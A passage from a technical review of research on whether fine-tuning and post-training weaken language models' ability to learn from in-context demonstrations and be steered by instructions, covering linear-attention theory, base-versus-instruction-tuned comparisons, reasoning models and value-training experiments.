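|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | σ² + s = 1.1 | σ² = 0.1 | σ² + s = 1.1 | σ² = 0.1 |
| All attention weights | σ² = 0.1 | σ² + s = 1.1 | σ² + 4s = 4.1 | σ² + s = 1.1 |
| Value matrix only | σ² + 2s/(d+4) = 0.32 | σ² + s/(d+4)² = 0.11 | σ² + (4d+10)s/(d+4) = 3.43 | σ² + s/(d+4)² = 0.11 |
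| Value matrix, with few-shot loss | σ² + 2s/(d+4) = 0.32 | σ² = 0.1 | σ² + (4d+10)s/(d+4) = 3.43 | σ² + 4s/(d+4)² = 0.15 |

### The opposite task

The opposite task, −θ₀, represents a correction in this model. Fine-tuning has taught the model one rule, and every demonstration in the prompt follows the reverse rule, much as with flipped labels.

After fine-tuning of all the weights, the error on the opposite task starts at 4.1, because the model confidently gives the old answer with the wrong sign. Demonstrations bring it down towards 1.1. On a chart of error against demonstrations this would look like a correction, and after eight demonstrations about two thirds of the error has gone. But 1.1 is also the error of a model that always predicts zero, and the optimal weights show that this is what the model is turning into. With M at zero and q at one, its prediction is

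$$\hat y=\frac{\theta_0\cdot x}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\theta_0\cdot x_i+y_i\big)$$

The first term is the old answer divided by the number of columns. Eight demonstrations shrink it to a ninth of its original size, but its sign never changes. The second term includes the demonstrated outputs only as a plain average, which doesn't depend on the query. Inputs are equally likely to point in either direction, so this average tends to zero under both the old rule and the new one, and the model can't use it to tell which rule applies.

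| Demonstrations of the opposite task | 0 | 8 | 20 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| All attention weights | 4.1 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.1 |
| Value matrix only (u = 1) | 3.43 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The model with only its value matrix fine-tuned starts out almost as wrong, with an error of 3.43, but after eight demonstrations it does about as well as the pretrained model. Fine-tuning changed its default prediction and left its learning from demonstrations nearly intact. In Bayesian terms, this is close to changing only the prior, while fine-tuning all the weights removes the evidence. The Bayesian account doesn't fit exactly. A Bayesian reasoner who got no evidence from the demonstrations would keep giving the old answer at full strength, but the fully fine-tuned model's answer fades because attention averages over more columns. A Bayesian reasoner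 with plenty of evidence would eventually drop the old rule, but the value-tuned model always keeps a ninth of it.

This is a reason to distrust falling error as a sign of correction. An engineer could check whether the model moves past the neutral point towards the demonstrated answer. For the sarcasm classifier, the probability of "positive" on sarcastic comments should fall well below the neutral 50%. The engineer could also demonstrate the behaviour the model already has. In the fully fine-tuned model, eight demonstrations of the target task raise the error on that task from 0.1 to 1.3, even though they agree with what the model already does. A stall at the neutral point can have other causes, though, since the GPT-3 models in Wei and colleagues' flipped-label experiment stalled there without any post-training.

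The few-shot loss has a drawback for correction. Training on demonstrations that always agree with the model slightly reduces the weight it gives them. On the target task, the stored answer and the contribution from the demonstrations add up, but on the opposite task they work against each other. This leaves seven ninths of the right answer, compared with eight ninths without the few-shot loss, and raises the limiting error from 0.11 to 0.15. The difference is small, but the error above the noise is proportional to the squared distance between the new task and the target task, so among tasks of equal strength it is largest for the exact opposite.

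Lee and colleagues also trained small linear-attention models on simulated data, with 20 demonstrations per prompt in pretraining. The measured errors on the target task matched the formulas. On the opposite task, fine-tuning only the value matrix with the zero-shot loss gave the lowest error after 20 demonstrations. Fine-tuning all the weights with both losses gave low error on the target task but higher few-shot error on the opposite task. Versions with separate query and key matrices, or with two attention heads, behaved similarly.

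### A test on a language model

To see whether the pattern appears in a real language model, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with about 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, each with reasoning generated by GPT-4.1 mini. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, and applied it either to the query, key and value weights together or to one kind at a time. For each version, they kept the learning rate that gave the best humanities score with no demonstrations (zero-shot). They then tested each version on humanities and other subjects, including STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), with zero and seven demonstrations.

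| Weights fine-tuned | Humanities, zero-shot | Humanities, 7-shot | STEM, zero-shot | STEM, 7-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 70.1% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| Query, key and value | 69.3% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Value only | 70.2% | 67.8% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Value only, with few-shot loss | 69.6% | 68.4% | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Query only | 66.1% | 68.6% | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Key only | 66.4% | 69.1% | 70.8% | 74.1% |

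The comparison between the second and third rows mostly supports the theory. Without demonstrations, both fine-tuned versions gained about six points on humanities. With seven demonstrations, the version with all three kinds of weights fine-tuned scored 4.1 points below the original model on humanities and 5.1 below it on STEM. The version with only the value weights fine-tuned scored 2.4 points below the original on humanities and 0.4 below it on STEM.

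Value-only fine-tuning lowered zero-shot accuracy on STEM by 5.5 points, and seven demonstrations recovered almost all of it. When all three kinds were fine-tuned, demonstrations lowered STEM accuracy further. The few-shot loss did slightly better on humanities with demonstrations and much worse on STEM, which fits the prediction that it favours the target task at the expense of others. The theory doesn't predict the 18-point fall in zero-shot STEM accuracy, though, because in the linear model the few-shot loss changes only u, which has no effect without demonstrations.

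The last two rows fit the theory less well. If changes to the query-key comparison cause the damage to in-context learning, fine-tuning only the query weights or only the key weights should do clear harm. But both versions kept more of their 7-shot humanities accuracy than the value-only version, and the key-only version improved on STEM. They also learned less of the target task, gaining only two to three points zero-shot, so the damage may partly depend on how much a model changes, not just where. The amount of change can't be the whole explanation, because the value-only version learned slightly more than the version with all three kinds of weights fine-tuned, yet lost less accuracy.

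None of these gaps is large relative to the likely error. The test set had 1,000 questions across four subject groups, so if the groups were about equal, each score has a sampling error of roughly three percentage points. The standard errors in the paper are much smaller, but they reflect only the variation between three runs on the same questions. Comparing models on identical questions removes some noise, but probably not enough for the 1.7-point difference between the second and third rows on 7-shot humanities to mean much.

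The test also measures a different kind of learning than the opposite task does. The seven demonstrations were ordinary exam questions with correct answers, so they elicited the model's existing knowledge and did not contradict it. Lee and colleagues also tried one less familiar task, in which the model chose the range containing an exam question's word count instead of answering the question. The original model scored 26.7% without demonstrations, close to chance. With seven demonstrations, the value-only version scored 47.8% and the version with all three kinds fine-tuned scored 46.6%. The paper gives no 7-shot score for the original model, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning made either version worse at using demonstrations.

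Two other experiments point to the query-key weights or to attention as a whole. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, measured how much more accurate Llama-2-7B was with correctly labelled demonstrations than with swapped labels. Full fine-tuning reduced this gap from 0.306 to 0.188, but fine-tuning with the attention weights frozen left it at 0.302.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, tested the division between query-key and value weights more directly. They measured how well models could find a planted item in a long text, using models with ordinary attention in a few layers and substitutes that need less computation in the rest. In a model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning on long mathematical reasoning cut accuracy from 88.0% to 48.4% in texts of 128,000 tokens. Restoring the old query and key weights raised accuracy to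 83.2%, while restoring the old value weights instead lowered it to 36.6%. This task differs from inferring a rule from demonstrations, but both require attention to pick out the relevant parts of the prompt.

### How far the theory applies to post-training

The same experiments show that fine-tuning does not always do this damage. When Zhou and colleagues trained on ordinary instruction data instead of long reasoning, retrieval mostly held up or improved. On their hardest task, with texts of 256,000 tokens, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 86.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the harm from reasoning data to training signals that come mostly from nearby words. Lee and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the query-key comparison interferes with zero-shot answers. Under both explanations, the effect of fine-tuning depends on what the training data reinforces.

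Fine-tuning can also build the ability that it destroys in the linear model. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) analyses another one-layer attention model, whose query-key weights learn during fine-tuning to attend to the informative words in the context. Training on prompts that often contain material the model has to use encourages it to keep comparing that material with the query, but the training prompts in Lee and colleagues' zero-shot regime never contain any.

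That regime is far narrower than commercial post-training, which covers many tasks and includes prompts with documents, earlier turns of conversation and sometimes demonstrations. The calculation also describes the weights that minimise the loss, and real fine-tuning usually stops well before reaching them. A model stopped partway would keep some of its query-key comparison.

The linear model also has only one attention layer, so the stored rule and the demonstrations have to pass through the same weighted average. A full transformer has many layers, each with several attention heads, and between them other layers that process each position separately. It could store a new default answer in one part of the network without changing the parts that process demonstrations. Only experiments can show whether training actually does this, so the linear model's exact result of 1.1 on the opposite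 task is best treated as an extreme case.

The Qwen test doesn't fill this gap, because Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had already been through post-training when the experiment began. The test measured the effect of further fine-tuning on one subject, starting from a model that could still gain 6.5 points on humanities from seven demonstrations. We would need a comparison with the base model to tell how much, if at all, the original post-training had weakened its ability to learn from examples.

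## Comparisons of released base and post-trained models

Many developers of open models publish both a base version and a post-trained version, so anyone can give the two the same demonstrations and compare the results. Wei and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in their flipped-label experiments, using Google's PaLM base models and their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. Both families date from 2022 and come in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

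### Flipped and arbitrary labels in PaLM

The prompts listed inputs and outputs with no written instruction. Each contained 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 for a two-way task, and the models labelled 100 test items per task. When all the demonstration labels were flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, meaning it gave the flipped label on roughly two thirds of the items. No Flan-PaLM model fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Flan-PaLM followed the flipped labels less than PaLM did at every size and on every task.

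With the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar", the instruction-tuned models did better than the base models. The gain was largest at the smallest size, where Flan-PaLM beat PaLM by an average of 9.6 points over six tasks and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The difference at that size varied widely by task. Flan-PaLM was 28 points ahead on film reviews but 23 points behind on sorting subjective from objective sentences.

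These two results are compatible if instruction tuning made each example stronger evidence but lowered the prior on the reversed rule by enough to outweigh that gain. Suppose a base model gives the reversed rule a prior of 0.05 and each demonstration multiplies its odds by 1.2, so the model needs 17 demonstrations to favour the rule. If tuning raises the factor to 1.3 but cuts the prior to 0.00001, the tuned model needs 44 demonstrations, more than the 32 in the prompt. "Foo" and "bar" have no ordinary meaning, so both models start at about even odds and the tuned one learns faster. After eight demonstrations, it gives the right mapping a probability of 89%, against 81% for the base model.

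A single post-trained model can show the same split. On film reviews, OpenAI's text-curie-001 scored 74 points lower at following reversed labels than arbitrary ones, so its failure with reversed labels was not a general failure to learn from demonstrations.

Flan-PaLM's training data offers a plausible cause. It included prompts with demonstrations, which rewards learning from them, but the labels in those demonstrations kept their ordinary meaning. A model could do well by relying on that meaning, and nothing in the training discouraged it. (Symbol tuning, a later method, trains on arbitrary labels for this reason.)

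Post-training does not always have this effect. The post-trained model text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels better than any GPT-3 model. Wei and colleagues did not treat GPT-3 and InstructGPT as the same models before and after post-training, because they could not tell whether the two families shared base models.

### Ninety tasks in three model families

Sorensen and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on three newer models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their Spectrum Suite has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, and most have no answer that is right for everyone. In many tasks, the model predicts one person's responses, such as a viewer's film ratings or a respondent's answers to the World Values Survey. One task uses individual annotators' judgments of whether a remark is sarcastic. This is close to the engineer's problem, because people disagree about sarcasm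 and the model has to learn whose judgment to follow. In other tasks, the model generates more draws from a random process or more items for a list.

Each prompt contained a task description followed by examples, within a limit of 1,024 tokens. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to each new output, given the examples before it. On multiple-choice tasks, they also checked whether the model's top answer was correct. They averaged the scores over every number of preceding examples, from one up to the most that would fit.

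Post-trained models are trained to use a chat format, so an unfamiliar layout could make them look worse than they are. Sorensen and colleagues therefore tried three formats for each post-trained model and reported the best, but used only one for the base models. The post-trained Llama did best with the base model's plain format, while the post-trained Gemma and Qwen did best with a chat prompt that explained in detail how to imitate the process behind the examples. Reporting the best of three formats favours the post-trained models, so a poor choice of format probably doesn't explain the cases where they did worse.

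| Tasks and measure | Comparisons | Worse after post-training | No significant change | Better after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Suite, accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Spectrum Suite multiple-choice, loss (Gemma and Qwen) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectrum Suite multiple-choice, loss (Llama) | 25 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Spectrum Suite free text, loss | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Capability benchmarks, accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

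The outcomes in the first row add up to 75, as expected for 25 tasks in three families, so the printed total of 76 is probably an error. The outcomes in the last row also add up to one less than the printed total. Two of the seven gains in accuracy came from predicting which chatbot responses a person would prefer, a task close to what preference training teaches.

The capability benchmarks were eight standard tests with one right answer per question, including MMLU and a film-review task. Post-trained models usually matched or beat their base models on these tests, even though the prompts had the same structure. Sorensen and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves models' ability to use demonstrations for elicitation but weakens steering.

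The contrast is real, but it does not show that post-trained models gain as much from demonstrations on the capability tests as base models do. The scores combine how well a model does without demonstrations with how much it improves from them, so a model that could already answer more questions could score higher despite improving less.

### Lost accuracy and overconfidence

Loss got worse far more often than accuracy did. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability. The World Values Survey task, in which the model predicts one respondent's answers, shows how far the two can diverge. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives its answers and how often those answers are correct.

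| Model | Loss, base | Loss, post-trained | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50 | 4.10 | 42.1% | 40.4% | 0.015 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.74 | 4.35 | 41.1% | 40.6% | 0.020 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 | 1.76 | 41.6% | 39.4% | 0.012 | 0.024 |

A loss of 1.50 means the model typically gave the respondent's actual answer a probability of 22%, and a loss of 4.10 means it gave 1.7%. Spreading probability evenly over ten options would give a loss of only 2.30. Post-trained Gemma still picked the right answer almost as often as its base model, so most of its extra loss seems to come from overconfidence rather than from being worse at identifying the respondent's answer.

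Overconfidence alone need not make a model harder to correct, since scaling up all the log-odds by the same factor changes neither the top answer nor the crossover point. It would still matter to an engineer who wants a realistic spread of answers rather than just the top label. On 22 generation tasks, such as naming a US state, base models given only a description produced an average of 5.8 distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, and adding three examples raised this to 44.2. For the post-trained models, the average rose only from 11.7 to 20.7.

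Uniform overconfidence cannot explain the falls in accuracy, because it leaves the top answer unchanged. With 35 significant falls against seven rises, post-training seems to have damaged something else as well, but the damage may be small. Sorensen and colleagues give exact accuracies for five multiple-choice tasks that they held out for testing Spectrum Tuning, their proposed remedy. Accuracy fell in nine of the 15 comparisons on these tasks and rose in six, and the average change was close to zero. The largest fall (5.7 points, for Qwen) and the largest rise (6.6 points, for Gemma) were both in predicting chatbot preferences. These five tasks are not a representative sample of the suite, but they show that many significant falls can occur alongside modest changes in accuracy.

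Sorensen and colleagues suggest three explanations, none of which they tested. Post-training may create priors so strong that demonstrations rarely override them. It may optimise too hard for tasks with a single correct answer, which would teach a model to commit to one answer when several are plausible. Or it may overfit models to particular benchmarks.

Their averages cannot distinguish a stronger prior from less learning per example, because that requires the whole learning curve and an average reduces the curve to a single score. The tasks also mix people whose answers match the model's default with people whose answers contradict it, and the model has to override its default only for the second group.

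### Resistance in base models

Base models also resist flipped labels, so resistance in a post-trained model may be partly inherited. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using up to eight demonstrations, and concluded that demonstrations cannot make models of this size adopt flipped labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero in every condition. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score zero.

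The accuracy figures in the paper's appendix are more useful. Six of the eight models are labelled as instruction-tuned and one, Llama 3.1 8B Base, as a base model. The paper does not specify which version of Qwen2.5 7B it used. The Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B is also included, which allows one comparison before and after post-training. Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian law to the same pair. The table shows accuracy on the five tasks that have two labels.

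| Task | Base, zero-shot | Base, 8 correct | Base, 8 flipped | Instruct, zero-shot | Instruct, 8 correct | Instruct, 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 90.5% | 91.9% | 37.4% | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Long film reviews | 77.2% | 92.2% | 41.1% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| Hate speech | 40.5% | 75.2% | 34.6% | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
| Paraphrases (news) | 66.0% | 71.1% | 54.4% | 69.2% | 64.6% | 44.7% |
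| Paraphrases (Quora) | 40.3% | 77.3% | 60.1% | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

Short film reviews allow the fairest comparison, because both versions started at about 90% accuracy. With eight flipped demonstrations, the base model gave the flipped label on 63% of the items and Instruct on 53%. Post-training seems to have added some resistance to the flipped labels. But the base model also did not come close to following the demonstrations completely, which would have lowered its accuracy to about 8%.

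The base model had lower accuracy with flipped labels than the post-trained model on six of the eight tasks. It responded more strongly on only five when measured by the accuracy gap between correct and flipped demonstrations. This is a modest difference in a single pair of models.

The accuracies also contradict the claim that models of this size cannot flip their labels. On short film reviews, the base model's accuracy fell from 66.4% with four flipped demonstrations to 37.4% with eight, so it was still falling steeply when the experiment stopped. Wei and colleagues used four times as many as eight demonstrations on their two-class tasks.

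The prompts also complicate the comparison because every one began with an instruction, such as to classify the review as "POS or NEG", even when the demonstrations reversed those labels. A post-trained model might keep the labels' ordinary meanings because it is following the instruction, not because it has learned less from the demonstrations. This objection doesn't apply to the PaLM prompts, which had no instruction.

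Demonstrations can still move more recent post-trained models away from answers they would otherwise get right. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested models up to Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 with 32 labelled film reviews in the prompt. They replaced some reviews with negated versions, such as "I can't say" that a film is wonderful, and updated the labels so that every demonstration stayed correct. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell in every model family, in some cases below the zero-shot score. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model that sees many negated examples treats the reversal as part of the task. They did not compare base and post-trained versions of the models.

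### Examples and reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers train this behavior largely through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some developers advise against giving these models examples by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which covers o3 and o4-mini, recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the requirements are complex, according to an excerpt quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek, which developed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, stopped using examples in its own evaluations because they might lower the scores.

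One possible reason is that older benchmark examples contain worse reasoning than these models produce on their own. Wang and colleagues tested this by using DeepSeek-R1's solutions as demonstrations. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. All five did worse with demonstrations than without. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three demonstrations lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%.

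Much of this damage came from following the demonstrations too closely. In one case, the demonstration and the test question both involved the digits 1 to 8. The model copied a step that split the digits into two groups with similar sums, although the new question was about divisibility by 22. In other cases, the model failed to carry over a method that would have helped. Removing the demonstrations after the model wrote its reasoning but before it answered recovered part of the loss.

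The models could learn from the demonstrations, but they used them badly when the examples were just included in the prompt. Wang and colleagues had the models compare the example problem with the new one, extract a general lesson, and then solve the new problem without seeing the worked solution. Accuracy rose above the zero-shot level. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, went from 34% to 48% on AIME this way.

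*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that examples can also lower accuracy in smaller models that do not produce long reasoning. On grade-school mathematics problems, Mathstral 7B, a mathematics model, scored 83.8% without examples and at most 74.2% with solutions from the dataset. It scored up to 83.6% when the examples were its own correct solutions, so most of the drop came from adapting to an unfamiliar style. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from 67.3% to as much as 80.3% with the dataset's solutions. But it reached 81.4% with the phrase "Let's think step by step" and no examples, which suggests that the examples mainly prompted it to reason before answering. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) likewise found that worked examples rarely helped strong models with mathematics and mostly aligned the format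 of their answers.

The same experiment by Pushkin and colleagues shows how many demonstrations a post-trained model needs before it changes its usual answer format. The dataset's solutions end with four hash signs and the final number, a format the models do not normally use. Strict scoring accepted only answers in this format. For lenient scoring, the researchers asked the model for its final number and accepted that.

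| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, strict | 3.0% | 14.7% | 52.8% | 72.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, lenient | 86.9% | 85.8% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, strict | 10.6% | 51.6% | 72.9% | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, lenient | 78.0% | 79.0% | 80.2% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Mathstral 7B, strict | 60.8% | 71.2% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 72.2% |
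| Mathstral 7B, lenient | 72.2% | 72.0% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 72.3% |

After one demonstration, Qwen solved most of the problems but almost never used the demonstrated format. It used the format on most of the problems it solved after about four demonstrations, and almost always after 16. Mathstral largely switched to the demonstrated format after one. Adding one sentence of instruction about the format raised Qwen's strict score with one demonstration from 3.0% to 83.3%, so testing it with only one or two examples would make it seem harder to correct than it was. Since the experiment included no base models, it can't show whether post-training caused Qwen's slow response to demonstrations.

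*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that examples can also limit how long a base model reasons about hard problems, so it tests its model on those problems without examples. On an easier mathematics benchmark, longer worked examples generally raised the scores of the base models it compared. The length of the examples seems to affect whether they help or hurt, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training alone makes examples harmful.

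Outside mathematics, reasoning models often benefit from examples. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy at sorting product reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.8% without examples to 91.3% with 30. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that four examples usually improved text classification. GPT-5.2 typically gained 1% to 3%, and 3.9% on a sarcasm dataset, while the much smaller Qwen3 8B often gained more than 10%. Exceptions included a 4.3% drop for Qwen3 8B on sorting questions by type. Examples also hurt performance on some reasoning puzzles in *Absurd World* (2026), which alters familiar situations to test reasoning. An updated DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules.

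A likely reason for the difference is how much new information the examples provide. A competition problem already determines its answer, so a worked solution to another problem adds little and may mislead. The boundary between "somewhat positive" and "very positive" is partly a convention, and examples can show which convention the user wants. The sarcasm classifier is closer to this sentiment case than to mathematics. None of these tests required a reasoning model to replace the answer it would otherwise give with a contradictory one, so lower scores on mathematics are poor evidence that such models resist correction.

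### Confounds in released pairs

Comparing a released base model with its post-trained version shows the combined effect of all the training between them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's technical report, describes supervised fine-tuning on thousands of worked conversations, then reinforcement learning, then a second round of fine-tuning on reasoning and other data, then more reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. If DeepSeek-R1 responded less to demonstrations than its base model, any of these stages could be responsible, as could the choice of data within a stage or the chat format. Flan-PaLM's training was much simpler, but comparing it with PaLM still can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the ordinary labels.

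In Spectrum Suite, post-training affected the three model families differently. It raised the loss of Gemma and Qwen on every multiple-choice task, but raised Llama's on fewer than half. On the five held-out tasks, calibration got worse in all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen but improved in four of five for Llama. Something in the training recipes presumably explains the difference, but the comparison can't identify it.

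The two models in a released pair may also behave differently before they see any demonstrations. On the hate-speech task, Llama's base model was right only 40.5% of the time without demonstrations, and Instruct 66.4%. Flipped demonstrations lowered accuracy to 34.6% and 53.7%. The base model ended up closer to the flipped labels, but it had also started closer, and its accuracy fell by only about six points while Instruct's fell by about 13. Instruct therefore looks less correctable than the base model by final accuracy, but more correctable by the change in accuracy.

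Model size also limits the evidence. The models in Spectrum Suite have at most 14 billion parameters, and companies that sell access to their strongest models often don't release the base versions. Sorensen and colleagues propose testing checkpoints saved after each stage of post-training, which would at least show at which stage steerability falls.

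## Controlled fine-tuning experiments

Some researchers avoid the confounds in released pairs by training one model in a known way and testing checkpoints saved during training. If the model responds less to its prompt at each later checkpoint, the training is the likely cause. Testing the checkpoints also shows whether the model becomes less responsive at the same time as it picks up a new habit. However, the training in these experiments is much narrower than commercial post-training.

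### Early evidence from training on one task

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) found that training on one task can wipe out few-shot performance on other tasks within a few hundred steps. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a pretrained model with 13 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and answer "True" or "False". With one demonstration in the prompt, the model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 17.6% to 0.15%, and its scores for translating into German and summarising news articles fell to zero.

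After 300 training steps, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90% of the trivia questions. After 500 steps, more than 99% of its translations were also "True" or "False". But its accuracy rose from 46% to 73% on a test task that resembled the training task.

To find out when the model learned this format, Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels in a copy of the training data. The copy could teach the model to answer "True" or "False", but not when each answer is right. At the start of training, the real and shuffled data pushed the weights in almost the same direction. By step 400 the two directions were very different, because the model had learned the format first and the task later.

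Their remedy trains in two stages. The first stage freezes the model and trains a "soft prompt", a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. The second stage freezes those vectors and trains the model with them in place. Because the vectors have already learned most of the format, the model's weights change less to fit it, and the user can remove the vectors for other tasks. After this training, trivia accuracy with one demonstration stayed at 17.6%, and the model did slightly better on the training task than after ordinary fine-tuning. Training the vectors and the model together left trivia accuracy below 1%, as did ordinary fine-tuning with a demonstration in every training prompt, perhaps because a demonstration with the same two labels gave the model nothing new to learn.

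A model that answers every question with "True" or "False" will fail at trivia whether or not it can still learn from the demonstration. A fall in score to 0.15% is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has lost in-context learning.

### Training towards one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues tracked a subtler kind of change, using everyday questions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions came from CDEval, a benchmark that sorts 2,953 questions into six dimensions of cultural values, including individualism versus collectivism, and assigns each answer to one side. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, for a total of twelve runs per model. Each run made three passes through 219 to 254 questions, with every question shown in both answer orders. The researchers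 kept all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

The paper applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. It calls the starting checkpoints "base models", but GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's post-training, so for at least that model, the experiment measures the effect of further training an existing assistant.

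Each checkpoint took three tests. In the default test, the model answered the question with no guidance. In the steering test, the prompt included a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and an instruction to follow it without exception. In the recognition test, the model had to pick which of the two answers fitted a stated principle, regardless of its own preference. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model chose correctly for both sides. A model that always picks the same side therefore scores zero, and one that guesses scores about 25%.

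None of these prompts contained demonstrations, so the experiment measures only steering by instruction. The researchers could have used the same questions to test steering by demonstration, for instance by including eight questions answered from the opposing side in the prompt, but they did not.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 on questions it was not trained on. For the free-form scores, Llama-3.1 answered in its own words, and GPT-5.6-Luna rated the answers from 1 to 7. A 4 is neutral, and a 7 means full agreement with the trained side (default) or the requested side (steering).

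| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steering, both sides averaged | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The share of steerable questions had already fallen from 88% to 27% after 48 updates. The drop was just as large on questions about work and family, two topics absent from training, so the models had learned more than a set of answers. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 showed the same general pattern.

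Both models remained much more steerable in free-form answers than on multiple-choice questions, so a multiple-choice test alone would have greatly understated their steerability. After 1,314 updates, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instruction. When the researchers removed the answer options and asked for the opposing view, its answers still leaned towards that view, though their average score had fallen from about 6.3 to 4.89. For GPT-4.1 mini, free-form steering towards the opposing side stayed high until the last two checkpoints, when it dropped.

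### How strongly the training pushes

With DPO, Dierking and colleagues varied how strongly the penalty held the model to its starting point. The trained side became the near-universal default at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty (β = 0.5) and fell below 25% with the weakest (β = 20). A default changes as soon as the trained answer becomes the more likely one, and training can keep raising its log-odds well past that point. An instruction can still outweigh a small preference, so a model can have an almost uniform default and remain easy to steer.

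The RLHF results were less consistent. In multiple-choice tests, steerability fell at every setting, and it fell faster when the penalty was weaker. In free-form answers, the loss of steerability increased with the length of training instead. At the end of training, the average steering score was 4.3 with β at 10 and 5.4 with β at 1,000, so the models with the stronger penalty were harder to steer. Many of these models also still favored the side the starting model preferred, regardless of which side the training rewarded. The rewarded preference therefore doesn't explain why they became hard to steer.

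A possible explanation is that the penalty compared only the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, which left the model free to drift in every other respect. Before training, the two answer letters received more than 90% of the next-token probability. After training with β at 10, they received 13%, and the judge rejected about three in ten free-form answers as malformed. This looks more like general damage to the model than a strong preference for one answer. It also makes the RLHF multiple-choice scores hard to interpret, because they compare two letters that the model would rarely produce.

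This weakness doesn't affect the supervised results. In six of the twelve final Llama models, the letters kept at least 80% of the probability, and steerability in those six was at most 0.9%.

### "Can't" or "won't"

When a model doesn't give the opposing view on request, it may be unable to recognise which answer expresses that view, or it may be able to but still give the trained answer. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures and use the recognition test to separate them. They classify a failure as "won't" if the model recognises both sides of the question and as "can't" if it doesn't.

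Most failures were of the "can't" kind, and recognition generally declined along with steerability. The researchers then trained the final Llama-3.1 models only on recognition questions, covering both sides. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90% after a few updates and ended at 95%, although the training included no steering prompts. On average, the models still chose the trained side by default 90% of the time. One model's rate fell to 35%, but ten of the twelve stayed at 92% or higher.

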